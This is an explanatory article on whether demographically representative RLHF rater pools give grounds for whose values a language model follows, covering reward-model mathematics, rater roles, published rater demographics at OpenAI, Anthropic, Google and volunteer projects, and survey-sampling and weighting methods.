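# Demographic representativeness of rater pools as a ground for whose values an AI model should follow

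## How do raters shape a model's values, and why would it matter who they are?

Companies that build language models, which are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that generate text, train them partly on human judgments. Paid workers, known as raters, annotators or labelers, read a model's outputs and mark which ones are better. The raters whose judgments enter a given training or evaluation set make up its rater pool. A pool is demographically representative if its shares of demographic groups, such as those defined by age, sex, ethnicity or education, match those of a stated population, called the target population.

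Rater pools have rarely resembled the public, and some researchers want companies to change that. One reason is quality, since an unrepresentative pool may produce a skewed model. Another is fairness, since people who live with these systems may have a claim to a say in how they behave, regardless of the effect on quality. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that the reasons for wanting representative or diverse pools remain underdeveloped in the literature. The wider field offers little guidance, since Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in.

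### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

After its first round of training, a language model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006 and soon produced scraps of web pages. Developers then train the model further in rounds known as post-training, one of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first train the model on good sample answers so that it responds to questions. Raters then compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly.

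Suppose a user asks whether the law should allow assisted dying, and the developers have the model answer twice. Answer A lays out the main arguments on each side and takes no position. Answer B argues that a competent adult with a terminal illness should have the right to a doctor's help in dying. Three raters compare the answers. The first prefers A for its balance. The second opposes assisted dying on religious grounds and picks A because B offends her. The third finds A evasive and picks B. The training data include two votes for A and one for B, but not the raters' reasons.

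A company may ask its raters to favour helpful and harmless answers. But *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify how to weigh it against a competing one, so raters have to decide which takes priority. They draw on their own outlook to do so. Developers nonetheless routinely treat raters as interchangeable instruments for collecting "objective" labels, according to *Label from Somewhere* (2026).

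The second model, called a reward model, assigns a number to any answer to any prompt. Developers often fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The gap between them is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will choose A, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. If two of three raters choose A, the odds are two to one, so the best-fitting gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives a two-thirds chance that a rater will choose A. If a developer instead records only the majority choice, the third rater's vote is lost, and fitting the scores makes the gap as wide as the other comparisons allow.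 To save money, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so those comparisons could not show any disagreement.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, at the ideal end point, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If A and B began equally likely and A scores higher by ln 2, A becomes twice as likely as B when β is 1, and 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely when β is 0.1. A pool that divides two to one can therefore yield a model that gives practically the same answer every time. If someone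 who shared the third rater's view replaced one of the two who chose A, the model would favour B by the same factor.

In real training, a reward model typically fits tens of thousands of comparisons at once, so no single rater has that much influence on it. But the model also scores answers that no rater has read, which can extend a pool's leanings well beyond the cases its members judged. The last step of InstructGPT's training, for example, used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their contractors, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for the contractors they had trained on. The models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the contractors shared. However, all the contractors had passed the same screening test, and results from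 one pool cannot show how a different pool would have chosen.

Much of what raters teach a model has little to do with morals. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, and notes that RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside methods that reward a model for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Who the raters are matters most where people disagree and a computer can't check the answer.

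Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested another method, AI feedback, in *Constitutional AI*. This method replaces the raters with a model that chooses the answer that better fits a short list of written principles.

### Value sources, authority, and two ideals for a pool

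A value source is any person, group or text from which a model gets its standards of good behaviour. Even in plain RLHF, raters are one value source among several. Ouyang and colleagues count themselves as another, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. They also count the customers whose prompts the model was trained on. They state explicitly that they do not claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

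A model's values can also come from a written text. Bai and colleagues used a list of about ten principles, which they say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. They also argue that a developer cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if these stay hidden. Their employer, Anthropic, has since made such a text central to its products. It reports that post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at behaviour in line with a written constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model. Smart and colleagues see a wider move from human raters to AI judges, though OpenAI still employs people it calls AI trainers, as Schwartz (2026) relates in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*. Where a text replaces raters, the question of who should supply the values becomes a question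 of who should write the text.

Any pool of raters whose judgments train a model is a source of its values. A contractor whose ratings shift a model's answers on assisted dying, for example, has influenced the model. But raters can have this influence without having authority, which would give developers a reason to follow their judgments because of who made them, whether or not the developers agree. Demographic representativeness is one proposed ground for that authority.

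Representativeness is easy to confuse with diversity, which is the presence of many different groups in a pool, in any proportions. Making a pool more diverse can make it less representative. Suppose that 2 percent of a target population have a terminal illness. A representative pool of 100 people would contain two of them. A developer who wants a diverse pool for questions about assisted dying may recruit fifteen, to hear from more of the people whom the law would affect most. The pool then no longer represents the population unless the developer gives those fifteen people's judgments less weight. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, favour some experiments with pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups, to see how much the model's answers change.

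### Three roles for a rater

The ideal a developer should pursue depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles, in which raters extend the judgment of the system's designers, supply evidence, or exercise authority. The roles differ most when designers and raters disagree.

On the **extension** view, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Raters should answer as they think the designers would. If the company's policy is to stay neutral on contested laws, the rater who preferred answer B has made a mistake, and the designers may overrule it without hesitation. The designers should recruit people who tend to agree with them, test recruits against answers they have already marked, and drop those whose answers differ too much. Coyne calls complaints about an unrepresentative pool "simply misplaced" here, and one would even expect the pool to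 lean towards people who resemble the designers.

Designers may want their model to follow public opinion or to get the facts right, and raters who carry out that wish will have to do the same. A representative pool could then be useful, but its usefulness would depend on the designers' preference and would end if they changed their minds.

Ratings can be evidence about facts, because raters may know things that the designers do not. Answer B might misstate what a drug does or which patients a law covers, and a doctor or lawyer is more likely to notice than a random member of the public. For such judgments, a developer should select raters for their knowledge. Using more raters can also help. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is independently right more often than wrong, a majority is right more often still, whether or not the raters are demographically representative. For example,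 three raters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 percent of the time.

Varied experience among raters matters because some facts are easier to see from certain positions in life. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social situation affects what they can know, to argue that outsiders often fail to foresee how a decision will hurt the people it affects. A disabled rater may notice that answer B puts pressure on disabled patients when healthy raters overlook it. González Barman and colleagues give an example from primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy centred on males and the bias came to light only after more women entered the field. These arguments support diversity, but they give no reason to match each group's exact share of the population, and on a question that affects a small minority they support including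 more raters from that minority than its share.

Ratings can also be evidence about what a community thinks. A developer may want to know whether most people in a country would find answer B offensive, and a rater pool can work like a poll for this purpose, though three raters are far too few. Coyne allows that an unusually perceptive observer might also report community standards well, but the default method is to sample the community in proportion. Expertise is no longer important here. The view of the rater who preferred B is part of the distribution the developer wants to measure, not an error, so the developer should keep the percentages and should not discard people for disagreeing with the rest.

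A representative sample of raters also measures opinion only if the raters have opinions on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings express no real preference, especially on the complex and value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. A rater who has never thought about assisted dying still has to choose a response. Matching the pool to the census would make such choices more representative, but no more informative about what the community believes.

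**Authority.** Authority gives designers a reason to act directly, whereas evidence gives them a reason to believe something, which they may then act on. If a panel with authority chooses answer A, the company should train the model towards A even if its staff think B is better and have found no mistake in the panel's reasoning. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature", and thinks it implausible that a lone rater has this authority merely from holding the job. Coyne suggests that a group might acquire it if the group is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers or their organization consent to its having the power. The first condition borrows from philosophers who defend sortition, the choice of political decision-makers by lottery.

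Whether raters need to be representative of the public therefore depends on which of these roles they have. Under extension, representativeness matters only if the designers happen to want it. When raters provide evidence about facts, their knowledge and varied experience matter instead. When they provide evidence about a community's views, a representative pool helps the developer estimate those views accurately, but a better instrument, such as an existing national survey, could replace it. Only under authority is the pool's resemblance to the public part of the reason for following its judgment. So a critic who shows that a company's raters are younger or better educated than the public has found a fault only if the raters had a role for which that matters. Coyne holds that the right role varies with the task, and that a company that screens raters for agreement with its staff cannot coherently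 also treat them as the public's representatives.

### The question of neutrality

A poll and a panel can look alike, since both collect judgments from people who match the population, but it is hard to justify treating a poll's result as a panel's decision. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers cannot work out what a model ought to do by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken. Even a perfect survey showing that 60 percent of a country favours legal assisted dying would not settle whether a model should speak as if that majority were right, or take any side at all.

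A defender of representative pools might draw a reply from Gabriel's own proposal. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles or processes that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true morality. Random sampling looks like a good candidate for such a process because it doesn't favor any view on assisted dying in advance or give the company's own staff special weight.

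But someone has to set up the sample, and doing so may involve moral judgments. Gabriel asks whether data about human values should include everyone or leave out people who are "manifestly unethical" or unreasonable. González Barman and colleagues ask who would define the range of reasonable views, and whether representation should be the main goal. They would bar racist and sexist values from raters' instructions and use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for drawing the boundary, though they grant that its interpretation is controversial. In the assisted dying case, a developer has to decide whether the rater with religious objections holds a reasonable view, whether the pool should match the public on religion, and which country's public to use. Each decision could change how many votes A and B get.

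A representative pool's claim to authority over a model's values depends on whether a developer can choose the pool without relying on any of the moral views in dispute. If so, people on every side could have reason to accept the pool's authority. If not, the developer has selected the pool partly on the basis of the values it was supposed to supply.

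## Who have the raters been, and who are they now?

The most detailed public descriptions of raters come from papers that AI companies published between 2020 and 2022. The pools in these papers ranged from a few dozen to a few hundred people, most of them under 55 and well educated, who worked almost entirely in English. Outsiders know much less about the people who rate today's models.

### OpenAI's first pools

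Before InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a model to summarise posts from the online forum Reddit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves, so the raters had what Coyne calls the extension role. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

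Twenty-one of these raters answered an optional survey, and of those, 43 percent were White, 45 percent were American and 30 percent were Filipino. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their raters had varied backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American". They didn't say which population they were comparing the raters with. The White share was higher than the world's but lower than that of the United States, which the Census Bureau puts at about 76 percent. They added that when people might disagree about what a model should do, the pool should include members of the groups that the model will affect.

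For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey. Of those, 53 percent identified as Southeast Asian and 32 percent as White, and they could choose more than one ethnicity. By nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89 percent had a university degree.

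These percentages come from very few people. Ten respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, and about half the pool did not reply, so the Southeast Asian share of the 40 contractors could be from 25 to 78 percent. The published categories include East Asian and Southeast Asian but not South Asian, so some of the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian. Later writers have also misreported the figures. González Barman and colleagues describe this pool as almost half American and a third Filipino, which fits the 2020 survey better than the 2022 one.

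OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked model outputs. The researchers checked how well these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 on the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively.

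OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but Ouyang and colleagues write that the law prevented them from hiring contractors by demographic criteria. The last question instead asked candidates what they knew about various groups. This could make the pool better at spotting offence, but it could not make the pool representative, because a person may recognise an insult to a religious minority without sharing that minority's views on, say, assisted dying.

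Ouyang and colleagues say that their raters are "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. They count themselves and OpenAI's customers as influences on the models too, and point out that the raters' preferences also depended on the instructions, on doing the task as a paid job, and on who was paying. The customers were also unrepresentative, because most had come off a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that wider participation would be enough, since no single model can match everybody's preferences at once.

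They also tested the finished model with a second group of raters, who came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did. This is some evidence that screening had not skewed the model toward unusual preferences. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people who disagree about morals could easily agree that InstructGPT was better.

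### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic recruited US workers, mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. Staff checked how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, expecting good writers to be good judges, but did not select for agreement. They later found that researchers and workers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons, where random choice would give 50. Screening probably explains some of the gap between this figure and OpenAI's 77 percent, but the tasks also differed, and OpenAI had trained its raters to share its standards.

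The most detailed demographic figures are for Anthropic's red team, people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that developers can correct it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US workers to do this for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, so the red team were also raters.

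Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a survey based on census categories. Ganguli and colleagues report that 79 percent of respondents were White, close to the census estimate of 75.8 percent, but that 66 percent had a college degree, twice the national share of 32.9 percent. (The table below uses their detailed breakdown, which gives slightly different figures.) Only one respondent identified as Hispanic and three as Asian, and none was under 25.

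| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 19 | 115 |
| Country | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All US-based |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 52% |
| White | 43% | 32% | 82% |
| College degree | 85% | 89% | 64% |
| Oldest raters | None aged 60 or over | None aged 65 or over | 2% aged 65 or over |

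All three surveys count people, but a reward model learns from judgments, and some raters supply far more of these than others. About 50 of the red team's 324 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. At one stage, about 20 people supplied some 80 percent of the data from the company's main rating work. Even if the whole red team had matched the census exactly, the training data would mostly have reflected the 50 busiest workers. The demographics of those 50 are unknown because the survey was anonymous and Ganguli and colleagues could not link its answers to anyone's work.

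### Google's pools

*LaMDA* (2022), on an early Google chatbot, similarly acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the raters and that the pool might not reflect the people who would use the system.

A later red-teaming project had a more varied pool. *STAR* (2024) reports that 24 percent of its red teamers and raters were Black and 13 percent Hispanic, compared with 9 percent and 1 percent in Anthropic's survey. But all of them lived in the United States, for what the paper describes as logistical reasons.

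### Volunteers

Some of the data researchers share openly come from volunteers. OpenAssistant, a project the German non-profit LAION began in 2022, invited anyone to write and rate chatbot conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of contributors at more than 13,000, working in 35 languages. A pool this large and open might seem more representative of the public than 40 contractors.

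The OpenAssistant contributor pool seems to have been much less representative, at least on sex. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that 89.1 percent of contributors identified as male and that their median age was 26. These figures come from 270 people, about 2 percent of all contributors, who answered an announcement on the project's Discord server. Active members were probably more likely to see the announcement and reply, so the true figures may differ. But active members also supplied most of the data, so the survey may describe the people who most influenced the model better than it describes the whole membership.

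OpenAssistant's recruitment shows how much a volunteer pool can depend on who hears about the project. English dominated because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. Spanish came next because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project. OpenAssistant also awarded points for contributions, with more for answers that other members ranked highly. This rewarded people for staying active and for writing what existing members liked.

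Chatbot Arena, a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, also relies on volunteers. Visitors talk to two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Ziems and colleagues note that its votes cover 96 languages but are overwhelmingly in English. They add that such projects tend to attract researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries.

### Why the pools are skewed

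The skew toward young graduates was an unintended result of these developers' decisions, beginning with where to look for workers. A company that uses an online marketplace can hire only the people who are on it. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which 75 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India. The researchers had not asked their own raters about their backgrounds, so they offered these figures instead. But the people who took the job may differ considerably from the marketplace's membership as a whole.

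Companies narrow the rater pool further by language and location. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was in English, which rules out most of the world's population as raters. Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries but went back to Americans after spot checks suggested that the international workers' data were considerably worse, though it did not study the difference systematically. Staff who judge quality by how sophisticated a worker's English is may also mark down people who write it as a second language, however good their judgment is.

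How raters are paid affects how much each one contributes. Anthropic's regular raters came in roughly equal numbers from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. But the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85 percent of the comparisons in a typical week. They chose to take on more work, and payment by the task gave them a reason to hurry. Someone paid by the task who thinks about a hard moral question for ten minutes earns less than someone who decides in one minute, and has less influence on the model.

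Researchers also keep pools small on purpose. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to stay in close contact with a few full-time contractors, whose questions they answered in a shared chat room. This makes ratings more consistent, but their pool of 40 people was too small to represent many groups in proportion. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the target population, a proportional share would be 0.4 people.

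Screening for agreement has a more direct effect, since it removes people who see things differently from the staff. It may not even improve the data. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed with them least, their reward model did not become more accurate. But that result concerns summaries, where a rater may disagree because of careless reading. On a question like assisted dying, a careful rater may also disagree with the staff, and a test of agreement can't distinguish that rater from a careless one.

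*LaMDA* suggests broader recruiting and some kind of statistical estimation as possible remedies for a skewed rater pool. A developer could give more weight to the judgments of under-represented groups, but this requires a record of which judgments came from which group. Anonymous surveys like Anthropic's and OpenAI's protect raters' privacy but do not provide that record. Weighting also cannot help if nobody from a group took part.

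### What is known about raters now

Public information about company raters is out of date. González Barman and colleagues tried to describe how OpenAI collects feedback for ChatGPT, but found that the company disclosed little, so they relied on the InstructGPT paper. The main examples of company raters in Ziems and colleagues' 2026 review are still InstructGPT and Anthropic's data from 2022. OpenAI still employs AI trainers, but years-old surveys of 19 and 21 people cannot show how old today's trainers are, where they live or what they believe.

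Ordinary users now give feedback as well. ChatGPT lets people rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and sometimes asks them to choose between two answers. González Barman and colleagues think this has greatly increased the diversity of the people giving feedback, who by January 2024 could come from 193 countries. Yet they suspect that users are younger and better educated than the public, that subscription fees keep some people from using the stronger models, and that some kinds of people are more likely than others to give feedback. Users of a free service also select themselves, much as OpenAssistant's volunteers did, though from a far larger group.

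Academic and company researchers have recruited more widely for some open datasets. Ziems and colleagues point to the University of Oxford's PRISM, which sought out people from 33 under-represented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment, which recruited 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov. They caution that crowdwork platforms still have few or no members in many parts of the world. Other datasets still rely on very small groups, such as a set of safety comparisons that Peking University built using 28 of its own annotators.

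AI feedback may matter more than any of this. Ziems and colleagues attribute its spread to a need for more ratings than human workers can supply. They argue that it shifts important decisions from the people who contribute data to the AI judge and whoever writes its prompts. If developers trained the judge on human ratings, it may also carry over the leanings of earlier rater pools. A company that uses AI feedback could therefore publish full demographics for its remaining raters and still leave out the people with the most influence over its model's values, the staff who write the judge's principles.

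## What would make a rater pool representative, and of whom?

The companies that described their early raters compared them with different populations or did not name one. To call a pool representative, a developer has to say which population it matches and in what way.

### Four meanings of the word

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), Chasalow and Levy find that "representative" has no single precise meaning. Suppose a developer wants 100 raters from a country with a religious majority of 90 percent and a minority of 10 percent. If "representative" means typical, 100 members of the majority would do, since the typical citizen belongs to it. If it means proportionate, the pool needs 90 people from the majority and 10 from the minority. If it means covering each group well enough to learn about it, 50 from each may be best. If it means entitled to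 act for others, as a member of parliament acts for a district, choosing the right number from each group is not enough, because it also matters whether the groups authorised these raters and can hold them to account.

People who complain about the make-up of rater pools usually mean "representative" in the sense of proportion, but it is easy to confuse this with the word's other meanings. *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, relied on typicality. Robert and Helen Lynd wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but also one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Black schoolchildren's answers out of at least one of their tables. Many readers took the study as a description of the whole country. Some machine learning researchers use the word to mean coverage. Chasalow and Levy cite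 Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji's "user-representative" datasets, which contain equal numbers from each subgroup of users so that a system can work well for all of them.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, writing in 1967, tied representativeness to likeness, the idea that some people can stand for others by resembling them. People can also speak for others because they have expertise or were elected, and Chasalow and Levy use a case from American farming to show how such grounds can conflict with likeness. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to estimate the local harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for other farmers because they were better than most at judging crops. In the 1920s, after the estimates had proved inaccurate, farmers began to report only on their own farms. The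 reporters' exceptional skill then became a drawback, since an exceptional farmer's harvest is poor evidence of what ordinary farmers harvest.

Rater pools face the same conflict, because a screening test that selects careful judges of a model's answers also makes the pool less like the public. The Department of Agriculture eventually turned to random samples, but it had to give up its long relationships with volunteers, and the new figures served government planners more than farmers. Farmers in the sample had no say over how the government used the data.

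### From Kiaer's miniature to random sampling

For most of the nineteenth century, official statisticians preferred to count everyone. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a carefully chosen sample could serve as an "approximate miniature" of a population. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer had tried two ways of choosing a sample. In one, he selected people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences could affect the choice. In the other, he used the census to decide how many people to take from each county and relied on fieldworkers to visit rich, middling and poor homes.

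The arbitrary rule was a forerunner of random sampling, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The great advantage of random sampling is that the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which traits matter. If 20 percent of a population is over 65, a random sample of 1,000 will include between about 175 and 225 people over 65 in 19 out of 20 draws. The sample will also tend to resemble the population on traits that no census records, such as having nursed a dying relative. But any single sample can be unrepresentative. The statistician Frederick Stephan remarked in 1939 that it is little comfort to the "victim of a poor draw" that errors balance out in the long run.

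Jerzy Neyman dealt with this problem in a 1934 paper that helped to establish random sampling. He called the method representative instead of the sample. He also formalised stratified sampling, in which a researcher divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. The chance of selection can differ between groups as long as the researcher knows it and corrects for it. The developer in the earlier example, who recruits fifteen terminally ill raters where two would be proportionate, can therefore still use a representative method, as long as she draws the fifteen at random from all terminally ill people and gives each one's judgments two fifteenths of the normal weight.

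Quota sampling matches each group's share of the population without selecting people at random. George Gallup, who made opinion polls famous in the United States in the 1930s, gave his interviewers a target for each group and let them find people to fill it. He presented the polls as scientific and democratic, and wrote of miniature electorates and a voice for the common man. Chasalow and Levy report the historian Sarah Igo's suggestion that his early polls reached too few Black Americans, immigrants, women and poor people, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' picture of a likely voter. In 1948 the polls were wrong about who would win the presidential election.

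A developer who asks a crowdwork platform for 200 people over 65 is also setting a quota. The pool will have the right number of older people, but only those who belong to the platform and accept the job.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

If a pool's proportions are wrong after the raters have finished, the developer can weight their judgments. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 raters are over 65, against 20 percent of the target population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool, so the older raters get 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.0 and the rest get 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. In RLHF, the developer would multiply each comparison's effect on the reward model's training by the weight of the rater who made it. If 30 percent of the older raters and 60 percent of the younger ones accept an answer, weighting lowers the pool's overall approval from 58.5 percent to 54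 percent, the figure a proportionate pool would have given.

This correction makes the estimate less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, which the blog Healthcare Economist explains as the size of an equally weighted sample that would be just as precise:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is each rater's weight. The weights in the example add up to 1,000, so the numerator is 1,000,000. The denominator is 50 × 4² plus 950 × 0.84², or about 1,474 with unrounded weights. The effective sample is therefore about 679 people. The 95 percent margin of error on a question that splits the pool evenly grows from 3.1 percentage points to 3.8.

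Survey statisticians describe the same loss as a design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê define this in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* as the variance of a result under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Here it is about 1.47. But unequal weights are not always wasteful. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that Kish had in mind weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency. A survey of businesses, for instance, may get more precise results by sampling more heavily from industries whose firms differ more from one another.

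Even with an effective sample of 679 for the whole pool, the older group still consists of 50 people, and the margin of error on their opinion alone is about 14 points. A weight of 4 makes each of them count four times, along with whatever is peculiar to them, but adds no information about the other older people in the country.

The loss is greater if the older raters also do less work, because the developer has to base the weights on the group's share of comparisons rather than its share of raters. If the 50 older raters supplied only 2 percent of the comparisons, each of their comparisons would need a weight of 10, and every 1,000 comparisons in the pool would be worth about 377. Even that figure is too high, because many comparisons by one person give less information about a group than the same number by different people.

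If the pool had nobody over 65, there would be no ratings from that group to weight. The developer could let raters in their late fifties stand in for them, but that would assume the two groups judge alike.

### Combinations of traits

A pool can match the population on every trait separately and still have the wrong mix of people. Suppose a population is divided equally among male graduates, female graduates, male non-graduates and female non-graduates. A pool of 50 male graduates and 50 female non-graduates matches it on sex and on education, but contains no female graduates or male non-graduates. If female graduates judge an answer differently from everyone else, the pool's ratings won't show it, even though its published figures for sex and education match the population.

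Matching the combinations too is difficult because their number multiplies with each added trait. Two sexes, six age bands, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and ten regions make 2,400 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 raters would leave at least 1,400 of them empty. Random sampling avoids systematic gaps like the one in the example, but a random sample of 1,000 would also leave at least 1,400 combinations empty.

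Kiaer compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one, however one cuts into it. Chasalow and Levy regard it as impossible for a sample to match a population on every variable and every combination of variables at once. They illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", whose characters try to assemble a body that represents all of humanity. One delegate might stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards or people sitting in armchairs, and in the end only the whole world is an adequate congress.

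A developer therefore has to choose a few traits to match. Chasalow and Levy note that a trait may matter because it predicts the judgments the developer wants to estimate, or because it has social or political importance. These two grounds can lead to different lists of traits. Religious observance might predict ratings of answers on assisted dying better than region does, but a pool with nobody from a country's poorest region could still seem unfair to the people who live there.

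### People who take part and people who don't

Even a pool that matches the population on every combination of the chosen traits may differ from it, because the pool's members agreed to take part. Suppose a fifth of people over 65 would agree to do rating work, and 60 percent of them find a certain answer acceptable, compared with 30 percent of those who would refuse. Then 36 percent of all people over 65 find the answer acceptable. A pool drawn from the willing will put the figure at about 60 percent, and adding more of these raters or giving them more weight will not bring it closer to 36.

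Random selection reduces this problem but does not remove it, since people can refuse to answer. Paid online studies rely on volunteers from the start. In *Who is the public?*, an account of a conference on public feedback about AI, Dai (2026) notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The same sum can be worth much more to someone in a poorer country. Conference participants were unsure how the pay rate affects who joins a study.

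People who sign up to rate chatbots may well also be more positive about AI than others of the same age, sex and education. Dai describes polling in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. It is less clear whether this difference in attitude would change how raters judge an answer on assisted dying. Dai thinks polls remain useful for coarse judgments, but would not trust their results to more than one significant figure.

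### Users, bystanders, nations, humanity

All these techniques take the target population as given. Dai considers several answers to who "the public" is. One is the users of AI products. Records of their conversations show how people behave when no researcher has set them a task. Dai has also used posts on a ChatGPT forum to learn what users care about, but she calls users a very particular choice of public. Another answer is the people who take part in studies and polls. Researchers can question them in more detail, but the setting is more artificial. A third is anyone who wants to report something, without waiting for a researcher to recruit them. Dai argues that the choice of public also affects which concerns count as important. A pool of ChatGPT users, for example, may have little to say about an answer's effects on people who never use ChatGPT.

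Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a wider group, a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect, including small children and animals, for whom somebody else might have to speak. Since a developer can't ask all of them, they propose choosing a subset whose feedback would lead to nearly the same model as feedback from everyone. A developer could choose it by stratified sampling or by the methods used to select citizens' assemblies. By this standard, a pool with too few women would pass if the men and women concerned judged outputs alike, and a pool that matched the census would fail if its volunteers were unusual in their judgments. Nobody can test this directly without the full population's feedback. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that stakeholders could elect their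 raters or delegate their say to people they trust, which would make the raters representatives in the political sense, whatever their demographics.

A nation is the most convenient population for a rater pool to represent, because its census gives the percentage of people in each demographic group. Humanity as a whole is the most inclusive population but the hardest to sample. Choosing one over the other can reverse the pool's overall judgment.

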